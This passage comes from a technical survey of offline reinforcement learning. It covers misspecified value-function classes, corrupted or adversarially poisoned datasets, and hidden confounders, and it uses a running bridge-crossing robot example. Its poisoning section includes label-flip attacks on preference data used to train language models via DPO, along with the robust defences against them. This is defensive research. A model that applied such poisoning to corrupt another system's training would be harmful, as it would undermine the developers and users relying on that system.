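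The learner described so far also has to search over all policies, which is computationally impractical. Xie and colleagues give a practical version, but its bound contains the cube root of $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$, so a small error loosens the guarantee more. Later work improved this dependence.

### Why a correct value function is not enough

The robot with candidates A and B failed even though it had good coverage and a class containing the truth. Another algorithm could have solved that problem easily by estimating the transition probabilities in each half, but this is hard when there are many states. Dylan Foster and co-authors proved in 2021 that no algorithm can always avoid this difficulty. Even if the data cover every policy well and the class contains the true value function, the number of samples needed can grow with the number of states, which function classes are meant to prevent.

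Assuming more about the value functions doesn't necessarily help. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) describes two results from 2021 that give exponential lower bounds on the number of samples, even when the value function of every policy is linear in known features.

Such a bound can arise from repeated extrapolation. Suppose the value at step $h$ is a coefficient $w_h$ times a feature of the state, and every recorded transition goes from a state with feature 1 to a state with feature 1.5, with no reward. Then $w_h=1.5\,w_{h+1}$, so an error in the last coefficient grows by half at each step back. It grows by a factor of about 2,200 in a 20-step problem and about 7.4 million in a 40-step problem. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows as the square of that factor.

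Completeness rules this out. It requires the update of every linear function to be linear, so a state with feature 1.5 would have to lead to one with feature 2.25, then 3.4, and so on, which is impossible over a long task if features are bounded. Under completeness, errors from successive steps add up, as in the third step of Xie and colleagues' proof, instead of multiplying.

Completeness can be a very demanding assumption, however. Golowich and Moitra point out that if it has to hold for every memoryless policy and each state has two distinct feature vectors, it is equivalent to the linear MDP assumption of Jin and colleagues, which requires the transition probabilities to be linear in the features.

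### The price of a small inherent Bellman error

A milder condition considers only greedy policies, which always take the action that a candidate function rates highest. Updating a function in the class under its own greedy policy gives a new function, which may lie outside the class. The inherent Bellman error, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$, is the largest distance from any of these updated functions to the nearest function in the class. It is zero when the class contains every update that ordinary value iteration would compute from its functions.

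If the data cover the whole state space, value iteration loses an amount proportional to $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$. Offline data rarely do that. As Golowich and Moitra remark, one shouldn't expect many records of cars driving off cliffs. They assume only that the data cover the policy that the learner wants to match, and give an efficient algorithm for linear classes whose expected shortfall is at most

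$$\mathscr C\cdot\mathrm{poly}(d,H)\cdot\Big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}}+\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big),$$

where $\mathscr C$ measures how well the data cover that policy and $\mathrm{poly}(d,H)$ is a polynomial in the number of features and steps. The square root makes small errors expensive. Leaving the other factors aside, an error of 0.01 costs 0.1, and cutting the loss to 0.01 takes a class a hundred times as accurate.

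They also prove that no offline algorithm can do better than the square root in general, even with two features, two steps and four actions. A learner that can gather its own data loses only in proportion to $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$, so a wrong class increases the loss more when the dataset is fixed.

A simplified version of their argument shows where the extra loss comes from. At the last step, one action has the feature vector $(1,\,1-\varepsilon/2)$ and the other $(-1,\,1+\varepsilon/2)$. The reward is the first feature times an unknown coefficient, either 1 or −1, plus the second feature. The data contain no information about this coefficient. A policy that tosses a coin earns 1 on average, since the first feature cancels. A learner that relies only on the known part of the reward prefers the second action, whose second feature is larger by $\varepsilon$. If the unknown coefficient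 is 1, that action earns only $\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the learner has given up almost the whole reward for an apparent gain of 0.01. The next state could also be one where the two small terms are swapped, and an inherent Bellman error of size $\varepsilon$ allows either state.

Randomising would solve the toy problem, so the full proof adds states in which the known advantage of one action is real and as large as about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. A policy that randomises to limit its losses in the toy problem's states loses reward in the added states. The algorithm makes the same trade-off. It adds random noise of size $\sigma$ to the coefficients before it picks the best action, so tiny differences no longer decide the choice. The remaining error from the class grows as $\varepsilon/\sigma$ and the loss from the noise grows roughly as $\sigma$, so the two are equal when $\sigma$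 is about $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

In this lower bound, the learner tries to match a policy that is not the best one in its environment. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether a learner that competes only with the best policy could get back to a loss proportional to $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$.

### Least squares puts the error in the wrong place

Every function in the class has some error, so it matters where the fitted function's error falls. In the straight-line example, the closest line misses the truth by 0.25 at every load. Least squares instead gives a line that is nearly right for light loads but misses by 0.82 at full load. Full loads make up only 2% of the records, so a large error there adds little to the average.

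Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, call this misspecification amplification and measure its worst case. Let $C_\infty$ be the density ratio, the largest factor by which any input can be more common in deployment than in the data. Suppose the class contains a function $\bar f$ within $\varepsilon$ of the truth at every input. With unlimited data, least squares can have a mean squared error arbitrarily close to $C_\infty\varepsilon^2$ in deployment, while $\bar f$ has an error of at most $\varepsilon^2$.

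If the robot always sets out with a full load, the density ratio is $1/0.02=50$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the squared error can therefore approach 0.125, compared with 0.0025 for $\bar f$. Their construction needs only two functions, and it applies to the bridge if the collapse probability at full load is 0.05 instead of 0.10.

| | Empty or half full (98% of records) | Full (2%) | Mean squared error on the records |
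|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.89 | 0.45 | |
| Function $\bar f$ | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.00250 |
| Function $g$ | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.00245 |

Least squares narrowly picks $g$, which predicts 0.80 for the fully loaded robot if it crosses. The robot therefore crosses and averages 0.45, instead of the 0.6 it would get on the long road. The squared error of this prediction is 0.1225, close to the limit.

Pessimism helps here only if the tolerance allows for misspecification. If the learner keeps functions that fit almost as well as the best one, it keeps $\bar f$ as long as the tolerance is above 0.00005. A tolerance that shrinks with more data eventually falls below that, and the score becomes 0.80 with no uncertainty left. If the tolerance also includes the extra $39\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ of Xie and colleagues, about 0.1 here, the learner keeps both functions, so the score is 0.40 and the robot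 takes the long road.

### Comparing functions only where they disagree

The function $g$ wins because it collects a small advantage on 98% of the records. Amortila and colleagues remove that advantage with a method called disagreement-based regression. It compares each candidate $f$ with every other candidate $f'$, but only on the inputs where the two differ by at least a threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\,\max_{f'\in\mathcal F}\;\frac1n\sum_{i:\,|f(x_i)-f'(x_i)|\ge\tau}\Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(f'(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big].$$

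For the robot, $\tau=3\varepsilon=0.15$. The two functions differ by 0.05 on light loads, which the filter drops, and by 0.40 on full loads, which it keeps. $\bar f$ is far better on full loads, so $g$ has a positive worst-case difference and $\bar f$ does not. The method therefore picks $\bar f$.

The general guarantee relies on $\bar f$ being within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Wherever a candidate differs from $\bar f$ by at least $2\varepsilon$, it is therefore at least as far from the truth as $\bar f$ is, so a bad candidate can't offset its large errors on some filtered inputs with small gains on others. As the data grow, the share of inputs where the chosen function is off by more than $4\varepsilon$ shrinks toward zero. For outcomes between −1 and 1, a class of 1,000 functions, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 95% confidence, that share of the recorded distribution is at most about $15{,}000/n$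 with $n$ records, or 1.5% with a million.

The squared error in use is then at most

$$17\varepsilon^2+O\Big(C_\infty\frac{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}\Big).$$

The 17 is $4^2+1$, where the 1 accounts for the error of $\bar f$ itself. The density ratio now multiplies only the part that disappears with more data. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the limit is 0.0425 instead of 0.125. This still allows an error of 0.21, the square root of 0.0425, which is enough to make a crossing worth 0.45 look better than the long road. If the density ratio is below 17, plain least squares has the smaller guaranteed limit. A variant reduces the 17 to 10 but needs more data.

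The method has several conditions.

- The relation between inputs and average outcomes must be the same in the data and in use, so it doesn't cover a bridge that was dry in the records and is wet now.
- The density ratio must be finite, which means that the data include every input that will occur.
- Some function in the class must be close to the truth at every input. If it is close only on average over the data, no method that outputs a member of the class can avoid the amplification.
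- The threshold must be at least $3\varepsilon$, although an extension chooses it from the data when $\varepsilon$ is unknown.

The method is also hard to compute because the filter makes the objective discontinuous in the candidate. Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear to be tractable.

They also put the filter into an existing offline algorithm that looks for a function consistent with its own Bellman update. Its shortfall is then at most on the order of

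$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac1{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{conc}}\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}},$$

whereas without the filter the first term is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{conc}}}$. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $C_{\mathrm{conc}}=50$, this is a difference between 0.5 and 3.5 out of 10, ignoring constants.

This algorithm is not pessimistic. The constant $C_{\mathrm{conc}}$ bounds the density ratio for every policy that the class can produce, whereas Xie and colleagues need coverage only of the policy they want to match. The filter therefore helps when the data cover all of these policies, but pessimistic methods are usually used when the data don't.

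The kind of coverage also matters. Density ratios compare how often each state and action occurs in the data and under a policy. A weaker requirement compares only the size of Bellman errors within the class on the data and along the policy's path, and it can hold even when density ratios are infinite. Under this requirement, earlier lower bounds imply that no algorithm can avoid the amplification.

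When density ratios are bounded, a learner can also avoid the amplification by dropping the function class and estimating the transitions of each state and action separately. The number of samples it needs then grows with the number of states. The robot has only three loads to tell apart, so this solution needs the fewest samples in its case.

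## What if the dataset was corrupted or poisoned?

The previous section assumed truthful records that the function class could not represent. Records can also be false because a sensor fails, someone mistypes an entry or an attacker edits the file. Suppose somebody replaces the one collapse among the robot's 100 recorded crossings with a safe crossing. The estimated collapse probability falls from 0.01 to zero, and under the normal approximation the shortcut scores 1, as it did with any record that had no collapses. Under the exact binomial interval the score rises from about 0.4 to 0.602, which is just enough to make the robot leave the long road for the shortcut.

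### Two ways to measure corruption

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapts ε-contamination, a definition from robust statistics. The dataset starts as $N$ clean transitions, each with a state, action, reward and next state. An adversary inspects all of them and replaces any $\varepsilon N$ with whatever it likes, and the learner sees only the result. The robot's altered file has $\varepsilon=0.01$.

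*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead gives the adversary a cumulative budget $\zeta$, which limits the sum, over all recorded steps, of the differences between the true Bellman update and the corrupted one. In a dataset of 100 records, a budget of 1 allows one record to be wrong by 1, or every record to be wrong by 0.01. Under ε-contamination, the second case would count as a dataset in which every record is corrupt.

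The adversaries also differ in timing, since Zhang's edits the dataset after collection and Ye's acts during collection, when a false next state changes the rest of that trajectory. For $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, Ye and colleagues relate the two measures by $\varepsilon=\zeta/(nH)$.

### An adversary that concentrates its budget

If every record in the dataset is a crossing, altering 1% of them shifts the collapse rate by at most 0.01 and the average reward by at most 0.11. Most datasets cover many decisions, however, and the adversary can concentrate all its changes on one of them.

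With 50 states and 4 actions there are 200 state-action pairs, so at least one pair is expected to make up no more than 1/200 of the records. An adversary who controls 1% of the records has twice as many as it needs to rewrite all of that pair's data. Under the formula of Zhang and colleagues, it can shift the pair's average reward by $SA\varepsilon=200\times0.01=2$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They turn this into a lower bound for linear MDPs with $d$ features and $H$ steps, which include the tabular case as $d=SA$. Take two environments with the same transitions. In both, some state-action pair A has mean reward $SA\varepsilon/2$. Pair B, which appears least often in the dataset, has mean reward 0 in the first environment and $SA\varepsilon$ in the second. If the second environment is the true one, the adversary changes every reward of 1 recorded at B to 0, which with reasonable probability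 takes at most $\varepsilon N$ changes. The dataset then looks just like one from the first environment.

A learner that chooses A loses $SA\varepsilon/2$ per step if the second environment is true, and a learner that chooses B loses as much if the first is true. Tossing a coin loses half of that in either case. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, for example, A pays 0.1 and B pays 0 or 0.2, so every learner risks losing at least 0.05 per step. The agent can repeat its choice for most of the $H$ steps. For any algorithm there is therefore an environment where, with probability at least 1/4, the shortfall is at least of order

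$$dH\varepsilon.$$

This bound does not depend on the number of records, so unlimited data does not remove the loss. It holds even if the adversary changes only rewards, and even if the learner designs the data collection itself before knowing the environment.

Zhang and colleagues contrast this with robust estimation of a single mean, where the error need not grow with the dimension. An offline dataset combines many estimation problems, and the adversary can target the one with the fewest records. Once $d$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$, no useful worst-case guarantee remains.

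### Robust least-squares value iteration

Their algorithm is a version of pessimistic value iteration that replaces the ordinary regression with a robust one, whose error stays limited when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data is arbitrary. It also splits the data at random into $H$ parts, one for each step, so the value estimate for step $h+1$ doesn't depend on the data used at step $h$. The only other change to the backward pass is a new penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$.

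If the data cover every direction of the feature space with a weight of at least $\xi$, the algorithm needs no penalty. Its shortfall then has one term that shrinks as $N$ grows and another, of order $(\sigma+H)H^2\varepsilon/\xi$, that does not, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. Since $\xi$ can't exceed $1/d$, the second term is at best of order $H^3d\varepsilon$, which matches the lower bound up to a factor of $H^2$. The bound is uninformative if $\varepsilon>\xi$, because the adversary can then rewrite all the data on the least-covered direction.

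Without full coverage, the algorithm needs a penalty that allows for the adversary. Leaving out constants and factors of $d$ and $H$, it is

$$\Gamma_h(s,a)\;\propto\;\Big(\frac1{\sqrt N}+\sqrt\varepsilon\Big)\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}.$$

Here $\Lambda_h$ is an average over the records (plus a small constant term), not a sum as in the previous section, so the last square root does not shrink as records accumulate. The $1/\sqrt N$ term covers sampling error, while the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ term covers the adversary's corruption and does not shrink with more records. If the designer omits the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ term, the penalty goes to zero while the bias remains, and the score can settle above the true value, as it did with a wrong function class.

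With the term included, the score is again a lower bound with high probability. Corruption adds an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\kappa\varepsilon}$ to the shortfall against any policy that the data cover, where $\kappa$ measures how much more often a part of the problem appears under that policy than in the data.

This penalty is safe but larger than it needs to be. For a table it equals about $H\sqrt{\varepsilon/\nu(s,a)}$, where $\nu(s,a)$ is the pair's share of the records. If all of the robot's records are crossings and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the penalty is a tenth of the reward range, or 1.1, which is ten times the damage the adversary can do. An earlier penalty from online learning, $H\varepsilon/\nu(s,a)$, is 0.11, exactly equal to that damage. But in linear problems the earlier penalty grows rapidly where data are sparse. In a simulation with a million records, three features and 1%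 contamination, Zhang and colleagues found that it grew far beyond the largest possible damage as coverage worsened, while theirs stayed bounded.

Nobody has shown whether the square root is unavoidable. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) has the same $\sqrt\varepsilon$ dependence under weaker coverage. It notes that the known lower bounds are linear in $\varepsilon$ and assume uniform coverage, and it leaves the gap open.

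### Why the learner has to be told ε

The learner can't work out $\varepsilon$ from the data. Suppose the robot has an enormous file in which 1% of the trips crossed the bridge, all of them safely, and the rest took the long road. The robot would have the same file if the data were clean and the bridge never fell, or if the bridge always fell and an adversary with $\varepsilon=0.01$ had rewritten every crossing.

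The first story describes a clean environment, so a learner that finds the best route in every clean environment, given enough data, must cross the bridge here. If the second story is true, it gets −10 instead of 0.6. Zhang and colleagues prove that any such learner can fail this way, for every $\varepsilon$ up to 1/2. In their example, one action gives a reward of 0.5, and the other appears to give 1 but actually gives 0. The data cover the first action well, so a learner that knew $\varepsilon$ could have matched its reward.

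Full coverage avoids the problem because no decision is rare enough for the adversary's records to dominate its data. A learner that can gather its own data also avoids it, because it can try the rare action often enough that a 1% share of false records hardly matters. To do this, however, the robot would have to cross a bridge that may fall.

If the robot knows that $\varepsilon\le0.01$, it can calculate how many collapses the adversary might have hidden. Suppose it has unlimited records and the recorded collapse rate is 0.01. All the altered records may be crossings, so the true rate could exceed the recorded one by as much as $\varepsilon$ divided by the share of crossings in the file.

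| Crossings as a share of the file | Highest possible collapse rate | Worst-case value of the shortcut | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.78 | bridge |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.67 | bridge |
| 10% | 0.11 | −0.21 | long road |
| 1% | 1 | −10 | long road |

Adding more records from the same source does not change this table. The robot crosses only if crossings make up at least 38% of the file. If the file is clean, the robot loses 0.29 per trip by being this cautious. If $\varepsilon$ is actually larger than 0.01, the true environment may lie outside the set and the guarantee no longer holds.

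### Giving less weight to unusual records

Ye and colleagues extend the theory to general function classes, for which they assume realizability and completeness. In ordinary least squares, the fitted function's total squared error on the records can grow in proportion to the adversary's budget $\zeta$. They limit the damage by dividing each record's squared error by a weight

$$\sigma_i^2=\max\Big(1,\frac{u_i}{\alpha}\Big),\qquad u_i=\max_{f,g}\frac{|f(z_i)-g(z_i)|}{D(f,g)},$$

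where $z_i$ is the state and action in record $i$, $f$ and $g$ are any two functions in the class, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the weights act. The denominator $D(f,g)$ measures how far the two functions differ over the whole dataset. Its square is a small constant $\lambda$ plus the sum of their squared differences, each divided by that record's own weight. The quantity $u_i$ is large if two functions in the class can differ a lot at record $i$ while nearly agreeing on the rest of the data. Such a record has few others like it, so a false entry there can change the fitted function most.

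Each weight $\sigma^2$ depends on all the others, so the algorithm starts with every weight at 1 and recalculates them until none more than doubles in a single pass. In a table with one entry per state-action pair, with $\alpha=0.1$ and ignoring $\lambda$, a pair with $m$ records has $u=\sigma/\sqrt m$. If the pair has 100 records or more, $\sigma^2$ stays at 1 and the records count fully. For a pair with 4 records, $\sigma^2$ rises to 5, 11 and then 17, where the algorithm stops (the exact solution is 25). Together, the 4 records then count for about a quarter of one record.

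In a table, this weighting doesn't change the pair's average reward, since all 4 records get the same weight. It raises the penalty, which for such rare pairs becomes proportional to $1/(\alpha m)$. Ye and colleagues set $\alpha$ in proportion to $1/\zeta$, so the penalty is proportional to $\zeta/m$, which is the most a budget of $\zeta$ can move an average of $m$ records. When one function is fitted to all the records, the weights also keep a few odd records from distorting the fit elsewhere.

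For total rewards of at most 1 per trajectory, the shortfall is then at most of order

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln\mathcal N}{Cn}}+\frac{\zeta}{Cn},$$

where $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the class and $C$ measures how well the data tell its functions apart. In linear problems with well-spread data, $C$ is of order $1/d$, so the corruption term is of order $d\zeta/n$. Ye and colleagues adapt the lower bound above to show that no algorithm can improve on this term. A budget that grows no faster than $\sqrt n$ leaves the rate of learning unchanged. If the adversary alters a fixed fraction of the records, $\zeta$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the term never shrinks.

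The constant $C$ amounts to a form of full coverage, under which Zhang's bound is already linear in $\varepsilon$. If the data cover only the best policy, the bound still contains a coverage coefficient that depends on the weights, so it is harder to interpret. The method also requires knowing $\zeta$. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues tune $\alpha$ instead, but a robot that can't test its policies has no clean returns to use for tuning.

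### What happens to pessimistic methods on benchmarks

In their experiments, Ye and colleagues trained ten value networks and used the disagreement among them both as the penalty and to set the weights. They compared this method, UWMSG, with MSG, the same method without the weights, and with two other pessimistic ensemble methods, EDAC and SAC-N. They tested the methods on three simulated walking and hopping robots, with random or adversarial changes to rewards or transitions. The average return over the 12 combinations was 2,213 for UWMSG, 1,084 for MSG, 630 for EDAC and 607 for SAC-N.

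The averages combine tasks with very different results. With random changes to the rewards of a two-legged walker, UWMSG scored 2,190, while EDAC and SAC-N both scored about −4. On the corresponding task for a running robot called HalfCheetah, SAC-N scored 7,358 and UWMSG scored 7,300, so pessimism without weights sometimes still works when the data is corrupted.

Copying the data collector can be more robust to corrupted data than pessimism. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) added random noise of one standard deviation to 30% of the transitions. The pessimistic methods EDAC and MSG lost much of their performance, especially when the noise affected observations or next states. Behavior cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, lost only 0.4% on average. It ignores rewards and next states, so corrupting those can't affect it, but it also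 can't improve much on the recorded behavior.

In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five methods on 12 tasks with 30% corruption. The scores below are averages for corruption of states, actions and rewards together, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. "Repaired" means the method trained on data that ADG had first cleaned.

| Method | Random noise | Random noise, repaired | Adversarial noise | Adversarial noise, repaired |
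|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL (pessimistic values) | 0.9 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 9.5 |
| IQL (stays close to the data) | 19.0 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 42.0 |
| RIQL (robust version of IQL) | 22.9 | 37.0 | 27.5 | 39.4 |
| DT (predicts action sequences) | 32.7 | 41.0 | 47.8 | 54.1 |
| RDT (robust version of DT) | 51.8 | 55.7 | 41.7 | 49.3 |

CQL, the explicitly pessimistic method, comes last in every column, partly because it scores near zero on some tasks even after repair. But on the full HalfCheetah dataset, random noise lowered its score to 0.3 and repair raised it to 33.9, so corruption explains much of the loss there.

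ADG uses two diffusion models (models that learn to remove noise from data). The first estimates how noisy each record is. The second learns from the records that look clean, then reconstructs the others. Liu and colleagues found that deleting all the corrupted records doesn't fully restore performance, particularly with small datasets, because the gaps also remove information about which record follows which. Reconstruction works because noise makes a record inconsistent with its neighbors. If a collapse were replaced by an ordinary safe crossing, the record would look consistent, so ADG couldn't detect the change.

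These tests are milder than the theory in how they corrupt the data. Random corruption spreads over the whole dataset and changes each number by at most about one standard deviation, whereas the adversary in the lower bound targets the least-recorded decision and can change its records by any amount. Adversarial noise in the table even hurt IQL and DT less than random noise did. So a high benchmark score is weak evidence of safety against an attacker who knows which records matter.

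*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) tested a different kind of damage by replacing 20%, 30% or 40% of the collected actions with random ones on two tasks. Its own method, DriftQL, performed best at every level on a cube-moving task. On a maze task, another method, ReBRAC, did better at the milder levels, and DriftQL did better at 40%. If the collector carries out the random actions, the records are still accurate, and the learner only has worse behavior to learn from.

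Some researchers look for certificates, which are proofs that a limited number of poisoned records can't change the result by more than a stated amount. According to *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier guarantees against general poisoning mostly covered simplified settings such as linear MDPs.

### False preferences

The records can also be human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two trajectories, or two answers from a language model, and the learner infers a reward function from their choices. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an adversary can alter a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons, changing both the trajectories' features and the choices.

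The method fits a reward model to the $1-\varepsilon$ share of comparisons that the model explains best, a procedure called trimming. Unless coverage is uniform, it then keeps every reward model that fits nearly as well and looks for a policy that does well under the worst of them. The tolerance for keeping a model includes a term proportional to $\varepsilon$. The method measures reward relative to a reference policy, because preferences reveal only differences in reward.

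The guarantee depends on the dataset's coverage. With uniform coverage, the shortfall is nearly proportional to the corrupted fraction $\varepsilon$. It grows as $\sqrt\varepsilon$ under one weaker coverage condition and as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ under another. At 1% corruption, ignoring other factors, these rates give shortfalls of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32. The results are for linear MDPs, and Mandal and colleagues leave the effect on fine-tuning large language models to later work.

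Trimming can remove genuine evidence of danger. Suppose the robot fits a collapse rate to the 99 of its 100 crossings that are easiest to explain together. Those are the 99 safe ones, so trimming deletes the only collapse, just as the attacker did. The resulting error is about $\varepsilon$, which an allowance for contamination covers. But a designer who trims and then computes an ordinary confidence interval, without that allowance, gets a score of 1 for the shortcut.

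Work on language models mostly uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. *CompassDPO* (2026) randomly flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels in a set of safety comparisons. Every method got worse as the rate rose, and plain DPO was highly sensitive because it follows whatever preference the label gives. Two corrections that treat all comparisons alike slowed the decline but still lost a good deal of performance at the higher rates. CompassDPO did best at every rate, by limiting updates that conflict with the model's current preference margin and updates that a few extreme examples dominate.

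*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who flips at most $K$ labels to steer the model toward a chosen policy. Its defenses drop or down-weight the comparisons whose flips would change the training update most. Dropping them helps most when the attacker concentrates on those comparisons, but it biases the result relative to training on clean data. The bounds hold for attacks of at most $K$ flips, so $K$ has the same role as $\varepsilon$ above.

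## What if the agent cannot observe something that matters?

Truthful records can still mislead a learner if they leave out something that affects the outcome. Suppose one day in ten is wet, the bridge collapses with probability 0.10 on wet days and never on dry ones, and neither the records nor the robot's sensors show the weather. The robot then treats the wet bridge and the dry bridge as one state. This is state aliasing, in which situations with different outcome probabilities look the same to the agent.

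### More data about a number that is false every day

Over all days the collapse rate is $0.1\times0.10=0.01$. If the recorded crossings happened equally often in both kinds of weather, the normal approximation gives the following sets.

| Crossings | 95% interval for $p$ | Score of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 to 0.030 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0098 to 0.0102 | 0.89 |

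The true collapse probability is 0 on a dry day and 0.10 on a wet one. After 10,000 crossings the interval contains neither value, so every environment in the set is wrong on every day, and more data only narrows the set around 0.01. If the robot starts work in a season when every day is wet, it averages −0.10, which is 0.97 below its score.

The pooled rate is still useful. A robot that crosses once a day in ordinary weather averages 0.89, because 0.01 is the correct rate for the mix of days in the records.

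A wider set can also restore the guarantee, even though no single member is right on all days. Suppose the set is state-action rectangular and contains, for each observed state and action, the next-state distribution that every hidden situation would produce. For the bridge, the range from 0 to 0.10 does this. The worst-case value $v$ of the learner's policy then satisfies

$$v(s)\;\le\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

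for every distribution $p$ in the set, where $a$ is the action that the policy takes in $s$. Whatever the weather, the distribution that actually applies at each step is one of these, so applying the inequality step after step shows that the true average return is at least $v$. The set therefore has to contain the distribution for each hidden situation, while a confidence interval aims only at their average. With the wider set the shortcut scores −0.10, the robot takes the long road, and in ordinary weather it gives up 0.29 per trip.

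### What memory is worth

A hidden factor that lasts for several steps breaks the Markov assumption, because the current observed state and action no longer determine the probabilities of the next state. Suppose the robot makes ten trips a day and a crew reopens the bridge immediately after each collapse. On the first trip of the day, the collapse probability is 0.01. After a collapse, the day must be wet, so the probability rises to 0.10 even though the observed state is the same. After ten safe crossings, the probability is about 0.004.

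A process like this is a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. The full process, including the weather, is Markov, but the agent sees only part of it. A memoryless policy chooses each action from the current observation alone, and in a POMDP it can do worse than a policy that also uses past observations. The table gives the average reward per day.

| Policy | Ordinary weather | Wet season |
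|---|---|---|
| Always the long road | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Always the shortcut | 8.9 | −1.0 |
| Shortcut until the day's first collapse, then the long road | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| Shortcut on dry days only (needs to see the weather) | 9.6 | 6.0 |

In ordinary weather, the best memoryless policy is to always take the shortcut, and remembering the day's collapses gives about a third of the gain that seeing the weather would. But finding the best policy with memory is much harder in general. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, note that a hidden state makes a tractable problem intractable, and that the usual one-step methods no longer yield an optimal policy.

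### A driver who could see the rain

The pooled collapse rate also depends on who collected the data. Imagine two towns.

- In the first, one day in ten is wet, and the driver crosses on half of all days, chosen at random.
- In the second, half of all days are wet. The driver looks at the sky and crosses on 90% of dry days and 10% of wet ones.

Both drivers cross on half of all days, and in both files 1% of the crossings end in a collapse. With one trip a day, the two files are statistically identical, so no amount of data can tell the towns apart. A robot that can't see the weather would average 0.89 on the shortcut in the first town and 0.45 in the second, where it should take the long road.

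The weather in the second town is an unobserved confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the recorded action and its outcome. Let $u$ be the hidden factor and $\pi_b$ the driver's policy. Bruns-Smith and Zhou compare the transition rule that the records reveal with the one the robot will face:

$$P_{\text{rec}}(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_u P(s'\mid s,a,u)\,P(u\mid s)\,\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)},$$

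$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_u P(s'\mid s,a,u)\,P(u\mid s).$$

They differ by the last factor in the first line, which depends on the driver. In the second town this factor is $0.1/0.5=0.2$ on wet days, so wet-day collapses get a fifth of their proper weight in the records, and the recorded rate is 0.01 instead of 0.05. If the driver had ignored the weather, the recorded rate on the same bridge would have been 0.05. The pooled rule therefore depends on both the environment and whoever collected the data, so a confidence set around it need not contain the environment.

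*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses a well-known medical case to motivate and test its method. An observational study suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers had to stop the hormone arm of the parallel randomised trial early because the incidence of heart disease was dangerously high.

### When the learner has to merge states

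A learner can also confuse states that its sensors do distinguish. Suppose there are so many states that each appears at most once in the data, and every function in the learner's class gives the same values to two of them. Even if the class contains the true value function, the learner has no means of telling the two apart. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that in the worst case it can do no better than merge them. For a deterministic policy $\pi$ that takes the same action throughout a merged group $\phi$, the merged transition rule is

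$$\bar T(\phi'\mid\phi)=\frac{\sum_{x\in\phi}\mu(x,\pi(x))\,T(\phi'\mid x,\pi(x))}{\sum_{x\in\phi}\mu(x,\pi(x))},$$

where $T$ is the true rule and $\mu$ is the distribution of the data. As on the bridge, each hidden situation counts in proportion to how often the collector met it.

The example has $H$ steps, two actions, and three states at each step, A, B and C. The learner treats A and B as a single state. The goal is to evaluate a policy that always takes action 1, which leads from A to B, from B to C, and from C to C. This policy is always in C from the third step on. The data collector takes action 1 once in $H^2$ steps on average. The other action moves about half of the remaining probability in A and B to C at each step and keeps A far more common than B.

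The merged rule therefore mostly reflects A's behavior, and action 1 takes A to B, which is still inside the group. Under the merged rule, the policy stays in the group with probability at least $(H-1)/(H+2)$ at each step. For $H=20$, this gives a probability of at least 2.7% that the policy is in the group at the last step. The true probability is zero, and at most about one in a million of the last-step records comes from the group. The learner needs these exponentially rare records to determine what the policy earns there.

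The usual measure of coverage does not reveal this. The policy's density ratio, which Jia and colleagues call the concentrability coefficient, is only of order $H^3$, but the same coefficient computed in the merged model grows exponentially with $H$. They prove that the worst-case number of samples needed grows with the merged coefficient, even when the class has only two functions and one of them is correct. They also give an algorithm whose sample requirement is polynomial in that coefficient, so the merged coefficient largely determines how hard the problem is.

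### Whole trajectories

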